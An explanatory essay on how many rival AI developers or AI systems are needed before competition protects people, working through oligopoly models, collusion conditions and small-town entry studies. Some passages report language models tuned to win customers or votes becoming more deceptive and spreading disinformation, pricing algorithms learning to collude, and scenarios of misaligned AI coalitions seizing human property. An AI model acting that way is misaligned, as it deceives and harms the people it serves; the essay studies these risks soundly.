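# How many rival AI systems are needed before competition protects humans

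## What could competition between AI systems protect people from?

In a market, competition protects buyers because a seller who charges too much or does poor work loses customers to one who offers better. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hope competition will protect people in the same way as AI systems take over more of the work and advice they depend on. If one system offers bad terms, people can turn to another. It is unclear how many systems this would take. A second AI system might not help much, just as a second seller does not always bring prices down.

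In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson describes the future he thinks most likely. Many organisations supply many AIs, the best AI in each field has rivals of similar ability, and law and competition together push suppliers to give customers more of what they want. Hanson compares this to living with large organisations today. A big company can outthink any single person, but competition between such organisations "keeps them tolerable". *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* discusses this remark. Will Rinehart (2026), in *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, extends the idea to how AI systems behave. Rinehart argues that the pressure to release new models has also given developers strong reasons to build better tools for checking them. One such tool is Petri, an automated auditor that takes a model through long, realistic scenarios and tries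 to elicit deception or sabotage.

### Developers as rivals, and AI systems as rivals

The phrase "rival AI systems" covers two situations, and evidence about one may tell us little about the other.

The rivals could be AI developers or the AI systems themselves. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI sell the use of their models, so they lose revenue when a customer leaves. AI systems could instead compete in pursuit of their own aims, which people may not have chosen. A system is misaligned when its aims differ from those of the people it serves. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect human-level systems to be misaligned by default because no one yet knows how to make a system reliably pursue the goals people want.

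Hanson's essay is mostly about developers. It treats an AI's "values" as something its maker and customers roughly choose, so they suffer most of the consequences if they get them wrong. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) allow for both situations in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. In their mathematical model, several advisers with different aims compete to influence one user. They write as if the advisers' designers were making the strategic choices, but they point out that the same mathematics applies if the designers are themselves AIs whose aims went astray in training.

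Rival developers can be counted by company, but counting rival AI systems that act for themselves requires working out which of them are really at odds. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), treats any amount of powerful machinery that "does not seriously compete with itself" as a single AI. On that definition, a million copies of a model working towards the same end are one AI, no matter how many customers rent them.

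The economics of markets with few sellers, and the price records of real industries, concern firms that seek profit and mostly obey the law. They are good evidence about AI developers, weaker evidence about an AI system that seeks something other than money, and weaker still about one that could take what it seeks. Evidence about such systems comes mainly from models and arguments, drawn from game theory on when an agent does better by trading than by seizing, and from the history of strong societies meeting weak ones. Experiments in which AI models set prices fall between these two kinds of evidence, because the model chooses the prices but an experimenter has given it the aim of earning a profit.

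Writers who think about AI systems as powers in their own right use different terms from economists. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a future unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes it, and multipolar if several do, whether they cooperate or fight. These labels describe who holds decisive power but not how everyone else fares. If two superintelligences divided the world between them, the future would be multipolar but could still be very bad for people.

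### Prices, advice and dispossession

People might want competition between AI systems to protect them in three ways, and there is no reason to expect the same number of rivals to be enough for all three.

Competition is most familiar as a protection against unfair prices and poor service. Suppose an accounting firm runs its bookkeeping on one developer's model, and the developer doubles the price or quietly substitutes a weaker model at the same price. If another developer sells something comparable, the firm can switch, and knowing this may be enough to stop the first developer from trying.

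Truthful advice is harder to get. Collina and colleagues describe a doctor who consults AI models about treatment. Each model favours better treatments, other things being equal, but also favours drugs from the company that built or sponsored it. A doctor with one such model gets biased recommendations, however cheap the subscription is. With several, the biases can offset one another. Each drug has only one maker, so if every relevant drug company has a model in the market, the biases cancel and the average of the models' aims exactly matches the doctor's. Hanson makes a similar but looser argument about propaganda. Teams of advertisers have long been able to outwit individuals, he argues, and what saves people, "if anything does", is that they hear many competing persuaders and trust other teams to tell them whom to believe.

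Customers can get good prices and bad advice at the same time, and competition for customers can itself make the advice worse. *Moloch's Bargain* (2026) tuned language models to win in simulated markets, elections and social media. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. This happened despite explicit instructions to the models to stay truthful. Real customers may catch more lies than simulated ones or punish them harder, but the result still casts some doubt on the idea that whatever wins customers also serves them. Rivalry helps in the doctor's case because each adviser has a reason to correct the others' bias, whereas the models in *Moloch's Bargain* gained by pleasing an audience.

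Finally, competition could protect people from having their property taken by force. *The case for AI property rights* (Guive Assadi, 2026) discusses the example of the Cherokees, who had made treaties with the United States government and largely taken up the farming methods that earlier presidents had urged on them. Andrew Jackson's administration still stripped them of their land and sent them to Oklahoma. Similarly, people might live on savings, shares and land while AI systems run most of the economy, until a group of those systems stops respecting their ownership. Hanson calls this a "grabby" revolution and thinks any coalition might attempt one if it believed it had enough force at that moment.

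If an AI system seized people's homes, switching to another supplier afterwards wouldn't get them back. Rival systems could protect people from a seizure only by blocking one another, or if each was deterred by what the others would do afterwards. Hanson relies on competition for good service and honest persuasion, but to prevent seizures he puts more weight on legal punishment and on the worry that a first revolution would make a second one easier, with the first winners as its victims. The number of systems therefore matters less than whether they would act together, and one strong system that opposed a seizure could protect people better than ten that went along with it.

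Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still offer a reason to want several rival AI systems. If each new superintelligence has a one-in-ten chance of sharing humanity's values and one defeats all the others, people have a one-in-ten chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population survives instead, about a tenth of it will be on humanity's side, and people might also gain some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hold this view tentatively, since people could also become civilian casualties in a long war between AIs. Their argument also assumes that each system's values are independent of the others', but systems trained in similar ways on similar data may all go wrong together.

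### What a monopolist costs a buyer

The economic half of the question needs a few exact terms, and a made-up example is the quickest way to them.

Suppose an AI service costs its seller $20 a month for each additional customer. The most that each of 100 potential customers would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $100 a month, so 70 would buy at $30 and 30 would buy at $70. Competitive terms are the price and quality a buyer would get if no seller could profitably hold out for more. Here the competitive price is $20, because a seller charging $25 would lose customers to one charging $24, and so on down to the seller's cost. At that price, 80 people subscribe. Someone who would have paid $90 gains $70 a month, and the 80 subscribers together gain $3,200 a month.

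A monopolist's best price would be $60, where it would have 40 customers and make $40 on each, or $1,600. At $50 it would have 50 customers and make $30 on each, and at $70 it would have 30 customers and make $50 on each, so either price would bring in $1,500. A seller's margin is the gap between the price and the cost of one more unit. In this example the monopolist's margin is $40, while under competition the margin would be zero.

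| | Competitive terms | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Price per month | $20 | $60 |
| Seller's margin | $0 | $40 |
| Customers | 80 | 40 |
| Buyers' total gain | $3,200 | $800 |
| Seller's gain | $0 | $1,600 |

The person who would have paid $90 still subscribes, but is $40 a month worse off. Forty others drop out altogether, although every one of them values the service at more than it costs to provide. Buyers lose $2,400 between them. The monopolist collects $1,600 of that and the remaining $800 goes to nobody. (The example ignores the cost of creating the service in the first place. For a leading AI model that cost is very large, and a price of $20 would never pay it back.)

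Most markets that matter for AI lie between these two cases. An oligopoly is a market with a few sellers, and a duopoly has exactly two. A second seller may bring the price well below $60, but it may also have no effect because of tacit collusion. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, since each expects the others to punish a price cut. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, stress that the sellers need not communicate at all.

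In the same example, two sellers both charge $60 and split the customers, so each earns $800 a month. If one drops its price to $59, it takes the whole market and earns almost $1,600 a month, but only until the other responds. If the other cuts its price to $20 and leaves it there, neither earns anything from then on, and the first seller has given up $800 a month indefinitely for one good month. Unless it badly needs the money now, it will keep its price at $60. Customers can switch sellers at any time, but they gain nothing by it because both charge the same price. Economists use models of price and the number of sellers to study whether a third seller, or a tenth, would break this pattern.

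### What the comparison with markets takes for granted

We can reason from markets to AI systems in general only if we assume that people have something to offer, that they can compare the alternatives and switch between them, and that everyone respects property.

Developers compete for customers' money, so even if competition drives prices down to cost, it does little for people with nothing to spend. Hanson divides the world into AIs, the owners of AIs and of the things AIs need (hardware, energy, patents, land), and everybody else. Almost everyone alive today belongs to the last group. If AI took over most work suddenly, Hanson writes, these people would lose most of their wealth, including the ability to earn a living wage.

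Writers disagree about what people would offer AI systems that trade on their own account. Salib and Goldstein expect people to offer partly resources, such as computing power in return for a new vaccine, and in the longer run labour. Even an AI that was better than people at every task might gain by leaving them to maintain the data centres, if that freed it for more valuable work. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument for peace through trade fails if people run out of things to offer. Assadi does not rely on labour. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he describes humans as possible "pure rentiers", who live on what they own and whom no AI needs to hire. Hanson had already compared this position to choosing a country to retire in, in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). A retiree may not much care whether the locals value their skills, but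 does care about low prices and not being robbed.

People can often compare prices and switch suppliers easily, but quality is harder to compare. Hanson concedes that firms sometimes cheat customers in ways the customers cannot see, though he considers such cases rare. In one version of the model by Collina and colleagues, the user works out how well she would do with each AI system and then uses only the best. A hospital could try this by running several systems on a few hundred past patients whose outcomes it knows, but someone asking just once whether to have an operation has no such record. Switching is also harder for a firm that has trained its staff and built its software around one supplier.

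Trade depends on respect for property, which textbooks can take for granted. Salib and Goldstein make this condition explicit when they argue that AIs should be able to own things and make contracts. They note that a contract is mostly useless to a party whose earnings anyone may confiscate, and that if people were free to destroy AIs, people's offers would "resemble threats much more than bargains". The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed, since an AI that can safely take a person's land has no need to buy it. A contract in which the AI promised not to attack wouldn't protect people either, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to hear the case.

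People who buy AI services today can rely on courts and police to protect their property and enforce the sale. That protection is in doubt when the question is whether AI systems could dispossess people. An argument that starts from a working market and concludes that enough rivals would keep people's property safe is circular, because a working market already depends on secure property.

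## How many sellers does economic theory say are enough?

Economic theory gives no single number, even where property is secure and sellers can only trade. Depending on how the sellers compete, two may be enough, ten may still charge noticeably more than their costs, or a thousand may charge what a monopolist would.

### Setting prices or setting quantities

The lowest number, two, comes from Joseph Bertrand, a French mathematician who wrote in 1883. In his model, sellers offer identical goods, each sets a price, and everyone buys from the cheapest seller, who can serve them all. In the earlier example, an AI service costs $20 a month per customer to provide, and a monopolist would charge $60. Two sellers would keep undercutting each other until both charged $20 and had no margin left, so a third seller would not lower the price further.

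But the second seller has to be as good as the first. Ivaldi and colleagues show that when one firm's product is worth a fixed amount more to every customer, that firm takes the whole market and charges its cost plus that amount. If two AI models each cost $20 a month to supply and the better one were worth $15 a month more, its developer could charge $35, and customers would be exactly as well off as if they had bought the weaker model for $20. So in a Bertrand market, the terms customers get depend on how good the second-best seller is.

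Antoine Augustin Cournot had proposed a different model in 1838. Each firm decides how much to sell, and the price settles at the level where buyers will take the total. In the example, the price has to fall by $1 to bring in one more customer. A firm that adds a customer therefore gains the margin on that customer and loses $1 on each customer it already has. It stops expanding when its number of customers equals the margin in dollars, because the gain and the loss are then equal.

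If that margin is m dollars, each of the n firms serves m customers, so together they serve n × m. The margin would be $80 with no customers (a price of $100 minus the cost of $20), and it falls by $1 with each customer. So m = 80 − n × m, which gives m = 80/(n + 1). For a monopolist, that is 80/2, or $40. Dividing 80/(n + 1) by 80/2 gives 2/(n + 1), the share of the monopoly margin that remains with n sellers. The 80 cancels out, so the share is the same in any market with a straight-line demand curve and a constant cost per unit.

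| Sellers | Price | Margin | Share of monopoly margin | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.00 | $40.00 | 100% | $800 |
| 2 | $46.67 | $26.67 | 67% | $1,422 |
| 3 | $40.00 | $20.00 | 50% | $1,800 |
| 4 | $36.00 | $16.00 | 40% | $2,048 |
| 5 | $33.33 | $13.33 | 33% | $2,222 |
| 6 | $31.43 | $11.43 | 29% | $2,351 |
| 7 | $30.00 | $10.00 | 25% | $2,450 |
| 8 | $28.89 | $8.89 | 22% | $2,528 |
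| 9 | $28.00 | $8.00 | 20% | $2,592 |
| 10 | $27.27 | $7.27 | 18% | $2,645 |

In this model, adding a second seller removes a third of the monopoly margin, while adding a tenth removes less than 2% of the monopoly margin. It takes 19 sellers to reduce the margin to a tenth of the monopolist's, and no number of sellers eliminates it. Whether three sellers are enough depends on how large a margin people will tolerate.

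One objection to Cournot's model is that its firms choose quantities, while most real sellers set prices. Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, showed that price competition can still produce Cournot's result. In their model, two firms build capacity, see what the other has built, and then set prices. Neither can sell more than its capacity allows, and the only equilibrium outcome is Cournot's.

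To see why, suppose the $20 pays for computing capacity that a developer must reserve in advance. Each of two developers reserves enough for about 27 customers. At $46.67 both sell all their capacity, so neither gains by cutting its price, because it couldn't serve the extra customers. Neither reserved more because each foresaw that extra capacity would push the price down. The result depends partly on which customers get served when the cheaper firm runs out, as Kreps and Scheinkman acknowledge. They call it "witless" to argue in the abstract about whether Cournot or Bertrand was right, since the answer depends on the details of each market. A developer that commits to data centres long before it knows demand looks like a Cournot firm, while one with idle chips looks more like a Bertrand firm. The same few developers might therefore give people poor terms during a shortage of computing power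 and good terms during a glut.

### When the same sellers meet every month

Both models end after one round. Sellers who meet again can punish a price cut, which is how the two firms in the earlier example came to charge $60. Ivaldi and colleagues derive how many sellers can keep prices up this way. Their condition uses the discount factor δ, the value to a firm today of a dollar received next period. At an interest rate of R per period, δ equals 1/(1 + R).

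Suppose n identical sellers all charge the monopoly price and share the monopoly profit π. A seller that sticks to this price earns π/n now and in every later period, which is worth π/n divided by (1 − δ) in today's money. A seller that undercuts the rest takes almost all of π once and then earns nothing, because the others drop their prices to cost for good. Sticking to the price pays if

π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, or equivalently δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

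To hold the monopoly price, two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and ten need 0.9. At a factor of 0.95, the limit is 20 sellers. In the running example, each of the 20 would earn $80 a month. That income is worth 80/0.05 = $1,600 today, the same amount a seller would make by cutting its price. With 21 sellers, each earns about $76 a month, which is worth only $1,524 today, so a seller gains by cutting its price. This market can therefore stay at the monopoly price with 20 sellers, even though Bertrand's model predicts the competitive price with only two.

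A discount factor of 0.95 is rather low for firms that set prices monthly, since it implies an interest rate above 5% a month. At a more ordinary rate of 10% a year, the limit depends on how often sellers can change their prices.

| Sellers can change prices | Discount factor between changes | Most sellers that can hold the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 0.9997 | about 3,800 |
| Every month | 0.992 | 126 |
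| Every year | 0.909 | 11 |
| Every three years | 0.751 | 4 |
| Every five years | 0.621 | 2 |

Large buyers can make collusion harder by offering large, infrequent contracts. Sellers then have more to gain from undercutting their rivals on each contract, and the rivals must wait longer to punish them. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the US government has bought vaccines in bulk to undo collusion. On the figures above, a government that bought AI services on three-year contracts would need only five equal bidders to prevent them from sustaining the monopoly price, while even a hundred sellers of monthly subscriptions could in principle sustain it.

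The condition only establishes when collusion is possible. Twenty patient sellers who all charge $20 are also in equilibrium, and Ivaldi and colleagues say that theory does not predict which equilibrium an industry will reach. They also think that larger groups find it harder to settle on a common price without talking, though they know of little research on this. A limit of 3,800 sellers suggests that the simple model leaves out whatever usually breaks collusion first.

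### Fast and patient AI sellers

AI pricing could raise the discount factor in two ways. Software can respond to a rival's price cut within minutes, which brings the period between price changes close to zero. Its designer can also choose how much weight it gives to future profits. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) finds that two algorithms can learn to hold collusive prices when they maximise their average profit over time, which amounts to a discount factor of one. With a factor of one, the condition above holds for any number of sellers.

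Sellers with fast pricing software may not need to punish each other for price cuts to keep prices high. According to *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, such software can support collusive prices without the usual collusive strategies, and if just one firm has better pricing technology than the rest, all of them can end up charging more. A firm gains little from a price cut if it knows a rival's software will match it before many customers notice.

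However, collusion lasts only if every seller is patient enough. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) proves that when two sellers have different discount factors, both must clear the threshold. One developer that is short of cash, or that badly wants market share before its next funding round, could be enough to bring prices down. With more sellers, it is more likely that at least one is in that position, so adding sellers may help buyers even when the average seller is very patient.

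Innovation also makes firms less patient. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if a newcomer's breakthrough has a probability ρ of driving out all the existing sellers in each period, those sellers behave as if their discount factor were (1 − ρ)δ. If δ is 0.95, a 10% risk per period lowers the maximum number of sellers who can hold the monopoly price from 20 to 6, and a 30% risk lowers it to 2. This seems to fit AI, where a leading model may be outclassed within months. But ρ is a risk per pricing period, and a risk of 10% a month is only about 0.35% a day. At that risk and an interest rate of 10% a year, a group of about 265 sellers who repriced daily could still hold the monopoly price. Frequent repricing could therefore outweigh the effect of innovation, at least if the sellers can see each other's prices.

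AI developers often can't see what their rivals charge, because they publish prices for ordinary use but negotiate with large customers in private. A seller who loses business then can't tell a rival's secret discount from a bad month, and may start a price war by mistake. In one case, fast reactions even help buyers. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) prove in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* that two firms can't collude if they sell identical goods, choose quantities, receive a continuous stream of noisy information, and can respond to it quickly. Firms that react at once to every noisy signal make so many costly mistakes that colluding is no longer worth it. The proof doesn't settle what happens when sellers set prices instead of quantities, but fast AI sellers look more worrying where prices are public than where they are private.

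### Selten's dividing line at five

In the repeated-play models, any firm can break a collusive agreement at any time. In *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition* (1973), the German economist Reinhard Selten instead assumed that agreements bind and asked whether firms would want to join one. He showed that the number of firms still matters a great deal, because a firm can profit by staying outside a cartel that others have formed.

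The model has three stages. First, each firm decides whether to take part in cartel talks, without knowing what the others have decided. Next, each participant proposes a list of quotas, which cap how much each member can sell. A list becomes binding if every firm on it has proposed that same list. Finally, all firms choose how much to sell, as in Cournot's model, but cartel members cannot exceed their quotas.

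In the running example, if every firm joins the cartel in the first stage, it serves 40 customers at $60 and shares $1,600 in profit. If there are at least three firms and one stays out, the rest still do best by serving 40 customers between them. The outsider serves 20 more, which lowers the price to $40, and earns $400. The outsider earns the same amount however many firms are in the cartel, but a member's share of the $1,600 shrinks as the cartel grows. The share is $533 with three firms, $400 with four and $320 with five. With up to four firms, nobody gains by staying out, so a cartel of the whole industry forms with certainty. With five, each firm would rather stay out and let the others form the cartel.

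If four out of five firms form a cartel, each member earns $200, slightly more than the $178 each firm gets with no cartel. But the firm left outside earns $400, and no firm has more reason than another to accept the worse role. In Selten's solution, each firm therefore joins with a probability of about 53%. All five join 4% of the time and exactly four join 18% of the time, so an effective cartel forms in about 22% of cases. With six firms, each joins only 19% of the time, and the chance of an effective cartel drops to 1.3%. With ten or more, it is below 0.01%.

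This is why Selten described four firms as few and six as many in his subtitle, but "many" means only that cartels are rare. Six firms without a cartel still charge $31.43 in Cournot's market and keep 29% of the monopoly margin.

The dividing line depends on firms being identical, with straight-line costs and demand, and Selten expects it to move if costs and demand take other forms. It also depends on a requirement that all firms be treated alike, without which cartels that leave some firms outside are stable in larger markets too. With five firms, a cartel of four that was certain to form would raise the price from $33.33 to $40, but with ten firms, the stable cartel has six members and raises the price by only 73 cents.

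Selten's model assumes that firms can make binding agreements. Competition law usually bans explicit cartels, so AI developers who obey it cannot sign the quota agreements in his model. But AI systems that could make credible promises to one another might reach stronger agreements than the model allows. Six sellers are enough to prevent a cartel in the model because no firm can commit to restricting its sales only if every other firm does the same. If firms could make that commitment, a firm that stayed out would have no cartel to take advantage of. With five firms, it would earn $178 by staying out and $320 by joining, and joining would also pay more with any larger number of firms.

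### When customers have trouble comparing

The models so far assume that customers can see every price without searching. In Diamond's *A Model of Price Adjustment* (1971), customers learn a seller's price only by visiting. Each period, every seller sets a price and every customer visits one seller, then either buys or waits until the next period to try another. After a finite time, the price reaches the monopoly level, which maximises the sellers' joint profit.

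A small change to the example shows why. Suppose every seller charges $20, the first quote is free, and each further quote takes $2 worth of a customer's time. A seller who raises the price to $21 loses nobody to a rival, because no one will give up $2 worth of time to save $1. All the sellers can do the same. Once customers expect to pay $21 everywhere, sellers can safely charge $22, and prices keep rising until they reach $60, where a further increase would lose more in sales than it gained. Cutting the price from there doesn't help a seller, because customers who went to other sellers never hear about it.

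This argument does not depend on the number of sellers. Diamond points out that a new firm would take an equal share of the customers and charge what the others charge. New firms would keep arriving until each could barely cover the cost of setting up, and customers would pay as much as before.

Ellison observes in the lecture notes *Consumer Search* (2022) that the price jumps from cost to the monopoly level as soon as searching costs anything, provided buyers still expect to gain enough at the monopoly price to make searching worthwhile. Real markets rarely behave like that, and economists have found several conditions under which the result fails.

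Stahl (1989), in *Oligopolistic Pricing with Sequential Consumer Search*, assumes that some customers, called shoppers, see all the prices for free. Sellers then vary their prices, sometimes going low to win the shoppers and sometimes going high to profit from everyone else. Average prices fall towards cost as the share of shoppers approaches 100%. But adding sellers makes pricing more like a monopoly's. To win the shoppers, a seller has to undercut one rival when there are two sellers but 49 when there are 50, so most sellers stop trying and charge the other customers a high price. When even the first quote has a search cost, *A Note on Costly Sequential Search and Oligopoly Pricing* finds an equilibrium in which the expected price doesn't depend on the number of sellers.

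Adding sellers does help when products differ, because customers have a reason to keep looking for a product that suits them better, and they compare prices as they go. In the model of *Pricing, product diversity, and search costs*, prices fall as firms are added and rise with the cost of searching. Diamond also expects reputation to keep the price below the monopoly level, though still above the competitive one, if sellers who charged less in the past attract more customers later.

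If AI assistants checked every seller's price in a second, nearly everyone would compare prices, and two equally good sellers might again be enough. But judging quality would still take effort, and sellers may try to keep prices hard to compare. Ellison describes a model by Wilson in which two firms choose how hard their prices are to find, and they never both make it as easy as possible. If one firm makes its price slightly harder to find, more customers visit the other first, so the other raises its price, which lets the first firm charge more too.

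## How many sellers have been enough in real markets?

Economic theory doesn't settle how many sellers are enough, so we need evidence from markets where buyers have faced one seller, two or five. Economists can seldom compare margins across these markets, because firms rarely reveal what one more unit costs them. In the late 1980s, the Stanford economists Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss found a way to study competition without margins, by comparing the number of firms in small towns with the number of people living there.

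### What the size of a town reveals

Every business has some costs that don't depend on how many customers it serves, such as the rent on a shop. If competition reduces what a firm earns from each customer, the firm needs more customers to cover those costs. An entry threshold is the smallest market in which a given number of firms can all cover them. Bresnahan and Reiss (1988) define the threshold for a single firm as the population below which a town has no firm and above which it has at least one.

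Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, give the example of a trade that supports its first firm at 2,000 customers and is fully competitive once each firm has 4,000. Suppose each firm has fixed costs of $100,000 a year. A lone firm that just breaks even must be making $50 on each customer, and a firm in the competitive market must be making $25. (Even full competition has to leave something here, or nobody could pay the rent.)

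A fourth firm enters a town when it expects to cover its costs. If all four firms would act as a cartel and keep making $50 a customer, the town needs 8,000 customers to support them. If they would compete fully, it needs 16,000. So if the fourth firm enters when the town has 15,240 customers, or 3,810 per firm, the firms are close to competing fully. Entry at 9,000 customers would mean they are closer to a cartel.

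The entry threshold ratio compares the number of customers needed per firm before and after one more firm enters. If one firm needs 2,000 customers and two need 6,000 between them, the number per firm rises to 3,000. The ratio is then 1.5, which suggests that the second firm's entry lowered margins. If two firms need only 4,000, the ratio is 1, and the second firm's entry has not changed what firms earn per customer.

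### Doctors, plumbers and tire dealers in 202 towns

For the 1991 study, Bresnahan and Reiss chose 202 isolated towns, typically county seats in the western United States. Each was at least 20 miles from the nearest town of 1,000 people and well away from any large city. The average population was 3,740. They counted firms from telephone books and trade lists, then visited some of the towns to check the counts.

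Bresnahan and Reiss estimated thresholds for the five trades that had enough firms in enough towns to analyze: doctors, dentists, druggists, plumbers and tire dealers. Because population is only a rough guide to demand, their statistical model also allowed for people living nearby, recent growth, incomes and other local conditions. A town needed about 500 people to support its first tire dealer or druggist, 700 to 900 for its first doctor or dentist, and at least twice that for its first plumber.

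The ratios below come from a variant of their main estimates, which leaves out the population measures that made no clear difference.

| Trade | Second firm | Third firm | Fourth firm | Fifth firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 2.33 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Dentists | 1.78 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Druggists | 2.08 | 1.58 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| Plumbers | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| Tire dealers | 2.10 | 1.24 | 1.03 | 1.06 |

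When there were two doctors, each needed more than twice as many people as a lone doctor did. After the third firm, most of the ratios are close to 1. Bresnahan and Reiss had expected a more gradual decline and were surprised that almost all the change came with the second and third firms. Individual figures are less certain than the overall pattern. For a third dentist, the main estimate was 0.79, compared with 1.11 in this variant.

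Plumbers are the exception, with ratios near 1 from the start, possibly because the phone book didn't list everyone who did plumbing. In the lecture slides *Entry*, Ellison asks how to count a minister and handyman who does some plumbing. If such people were common, a town's only listed plumber already had competition.

Part of the jump at the second firm may be unrelated to margins. A second doctor who pays more for premises, or takes longer to build up a list of patients, needs a bigger town even if fees stay the same. Ellison interprets the ratios as a 40–50% fall in profit per customer in every trade except plumbing, but this assumes that all entrants have the same fixed costs. When Bresnahan and Reiss made the same assumption in their estimates, the ratios for a second firm in those four trades were between 1.32 and 1.68, which implies a fall of 24–40%. The assumption mostly didn't fit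 their data, because later entrants seemed to have higher fixed costs. The second firm still made a large difference, but probably a smaller one than the table suggests.

The towns' isolation also mattered. Among towns at least 40 miles from the next one of any size, the ratio for a second doctor was 1.93. In a sample that included less isolated places, it was only 1.05. A lone doctor whose patients could easily drive to another town had little monopoly power, so a second doctor changed little.

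### What tire buyers paid

Threshold ratios measure changes in competition, not its level. A ratio near 1 after the third firm could mean that the market has become competitive, or that the sellers are a cartel that admits every newcomer, with each member still earning the same amount per customer. Bresnahan and Reiss needed prices to tell the two apart, so in the winter of 1990 they had an interviewer telephone tire dealers and ask the price of a common size of radial tire.

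| Dealers in the market | Average price | Median price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $54.90 | $53.90 |
| 2 | $55.70 | $55.00 |
| 3 | $54.40 | $52.90 |
| 4 | $51.60 | $50.90 |
| 5 | $52.00 | $49.80 |
| Large urban market | $45.60 | $43.20 |

These raw figures mix brands and qualities, so Bresnahan and Reiss adjusted for brand, mileage rating and local retail wages. They then could not distinguish prices in towns with one dealer from those in towns with two. Prices were lower with three dealers, and about the same with four or five as with three. Prices were about 8% lower with five dealers than with one. Prices in the urban market, the southern San Francisco Bay Area, were about 20% lower still.

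Five dealers therefore gave buyers only about a quarter of the saving that city buyers got. If city dealers had no margin and the same costs as rural dealers, five rural dealers were keeping almost three-quarters of the monopoly margin, whereas Cournot's model predicts a third. The true share would be lower if city dealers had cheaper supplies, and higher if they kept some margin themselves. The comparison also rests on 17 dealers in one urban area. Even so, it suggests that buyers may not yet get competitive terms at the point where the ratios flatten. For tires, going from five dealers to a couple of hundred seems to have lowered prices by more than twice as much as going from one to five. That seems at odds with one lesson the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017) drew from the study, that concentration must be very high before it makes a big difference.

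The survey also doesn't fit the thresholds well. A ratio of about 2 for the second tire dealer should mean a sharp fall in margins, yet dealers in markets with two charged as much as those with no rival. Higher fixed costs for the second dealer could explain part of the ratio. The price estimates are also imprecise by a few dollars, about as much as the whole fall from one dealer to five, so they could have missed a modest price cut. Taken at face value, though, the estimates show that prices fell only once a market had a third dealer.

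Comparing prices across places has a weakness of its own, because firms choose where to open. *Static Entry Models* (Collard-Wexler, 2007) gives the example of Office Depot and Staples, two American office-supply chains. Prices were lower in cities that had both, but perhaps both chains had chosen cities where costs were low. Low costs could also explain the lower prices in towns with several tire dealers.

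Berry and Waldfogel's study of radio advertising dealt with part of this problem by using a city's population to predict how many stations it would have. Ellison reports their estimate that if the number of stations in 135 US markets fell from 2,509 to 649, or from about 19 per market to about 5, advertisers would pay roughly 18% more to reach each listener. This increase is similar in size to the price gap between markets with five tire dealers and big cities, but the reason is different. In their model, fewer stations attract fewer listeners, so there is less of an audience to sell.

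Berry and Waldfogel nevertheless judged 649 stations better overall, because the fixed costs of running them would fall from $5.0 billion to $1.1 billion. Their calculation leaves out listeners' enjoyment, and Ellison points out that treating all listeners as interchangeable to advertisers guarantees the conclusion that there are too many stations. The calculation still shows that the number of sellers that produces the lowest price may not be the best number after accounting for the cost of running them all.

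### Does a ratio near one mean that competition has stopped growing?

Comparing the ratio for a second firm with the ratio for a third may be a mistake. In *Market Size and Competition*, Grant, Kesternich and colleagues (2019) found that the ratios implied by Cournot's model rise before they fall when demand follows a straight line. The earlier example of an AI service with 100 potential customers shows why.

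| Sellers | Margin | Customers | Sellers' joint profit | Entry threshold ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40.00 | 40.0 | $1,600 | – |
| 2 | $26.67 | 53.3 | $1,422 | 1.125 |
| 3 | $20.00 | 60.0 | $1,200 | 1.185 |
| 4 | $16.00 | 64.0 | $1,024 | 1.172 |
| 5 | $13.33 | 66.7 | $889 | 1.152 |

The second seller cuts the margin most, but the lower price also brings in 13 more customers, so the sellers' joint profit falls by only 11%. The third seller cuts the margin by a quarter and brings in fewer than seven more customers, so joint profit falls by 16%. Because the threshold ratio depends on joint profit, it makes the third seller look more important than the second, even though the third lowers the price less.

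Grant and colleagues advise comparing ratios only from the third firm onwards, although the ratios can fall from the start if demand responds little to price. They suspect that nobody noticed the problem earlier because Bresnahan and Reiss mislabelled a table in the 1991 paper. The table's Cournot figures compare total market sizes, not market sizes per firm, and the ratios of total sizes do fall steadily.

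This critique makes the 1991 results more striking. The ratios for a second firm are around 2, far above Cournot's 1.125, so the second firm either reduced margins much more than the model predicts or had much higher costs. The ratios for the fourth and fifth firms are mostly below the 1.17 and 1.15 that steadily falling margins would produce. In most of these trades, margins seem to have nearly stopped falling once there were three firms, and the tire prices suggest they stopped well above zero.

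### When the sellers are not alike

A second seller made much less difference among new-car dealers than among small-town doctors or tire dealers. New-car dealers differ more from one another, while doctors have similar training and tire dealers sell similar tires. *Entry in Monopoly Markets* (Bresnahan and Reiss, 1990) estimated how large isolated markets had to be to support one or two new-car dealers, and concluded that a second dealer did not lower margins by much. The first dealers had not kept rivals out, so blocked entry does not explain the small effect.

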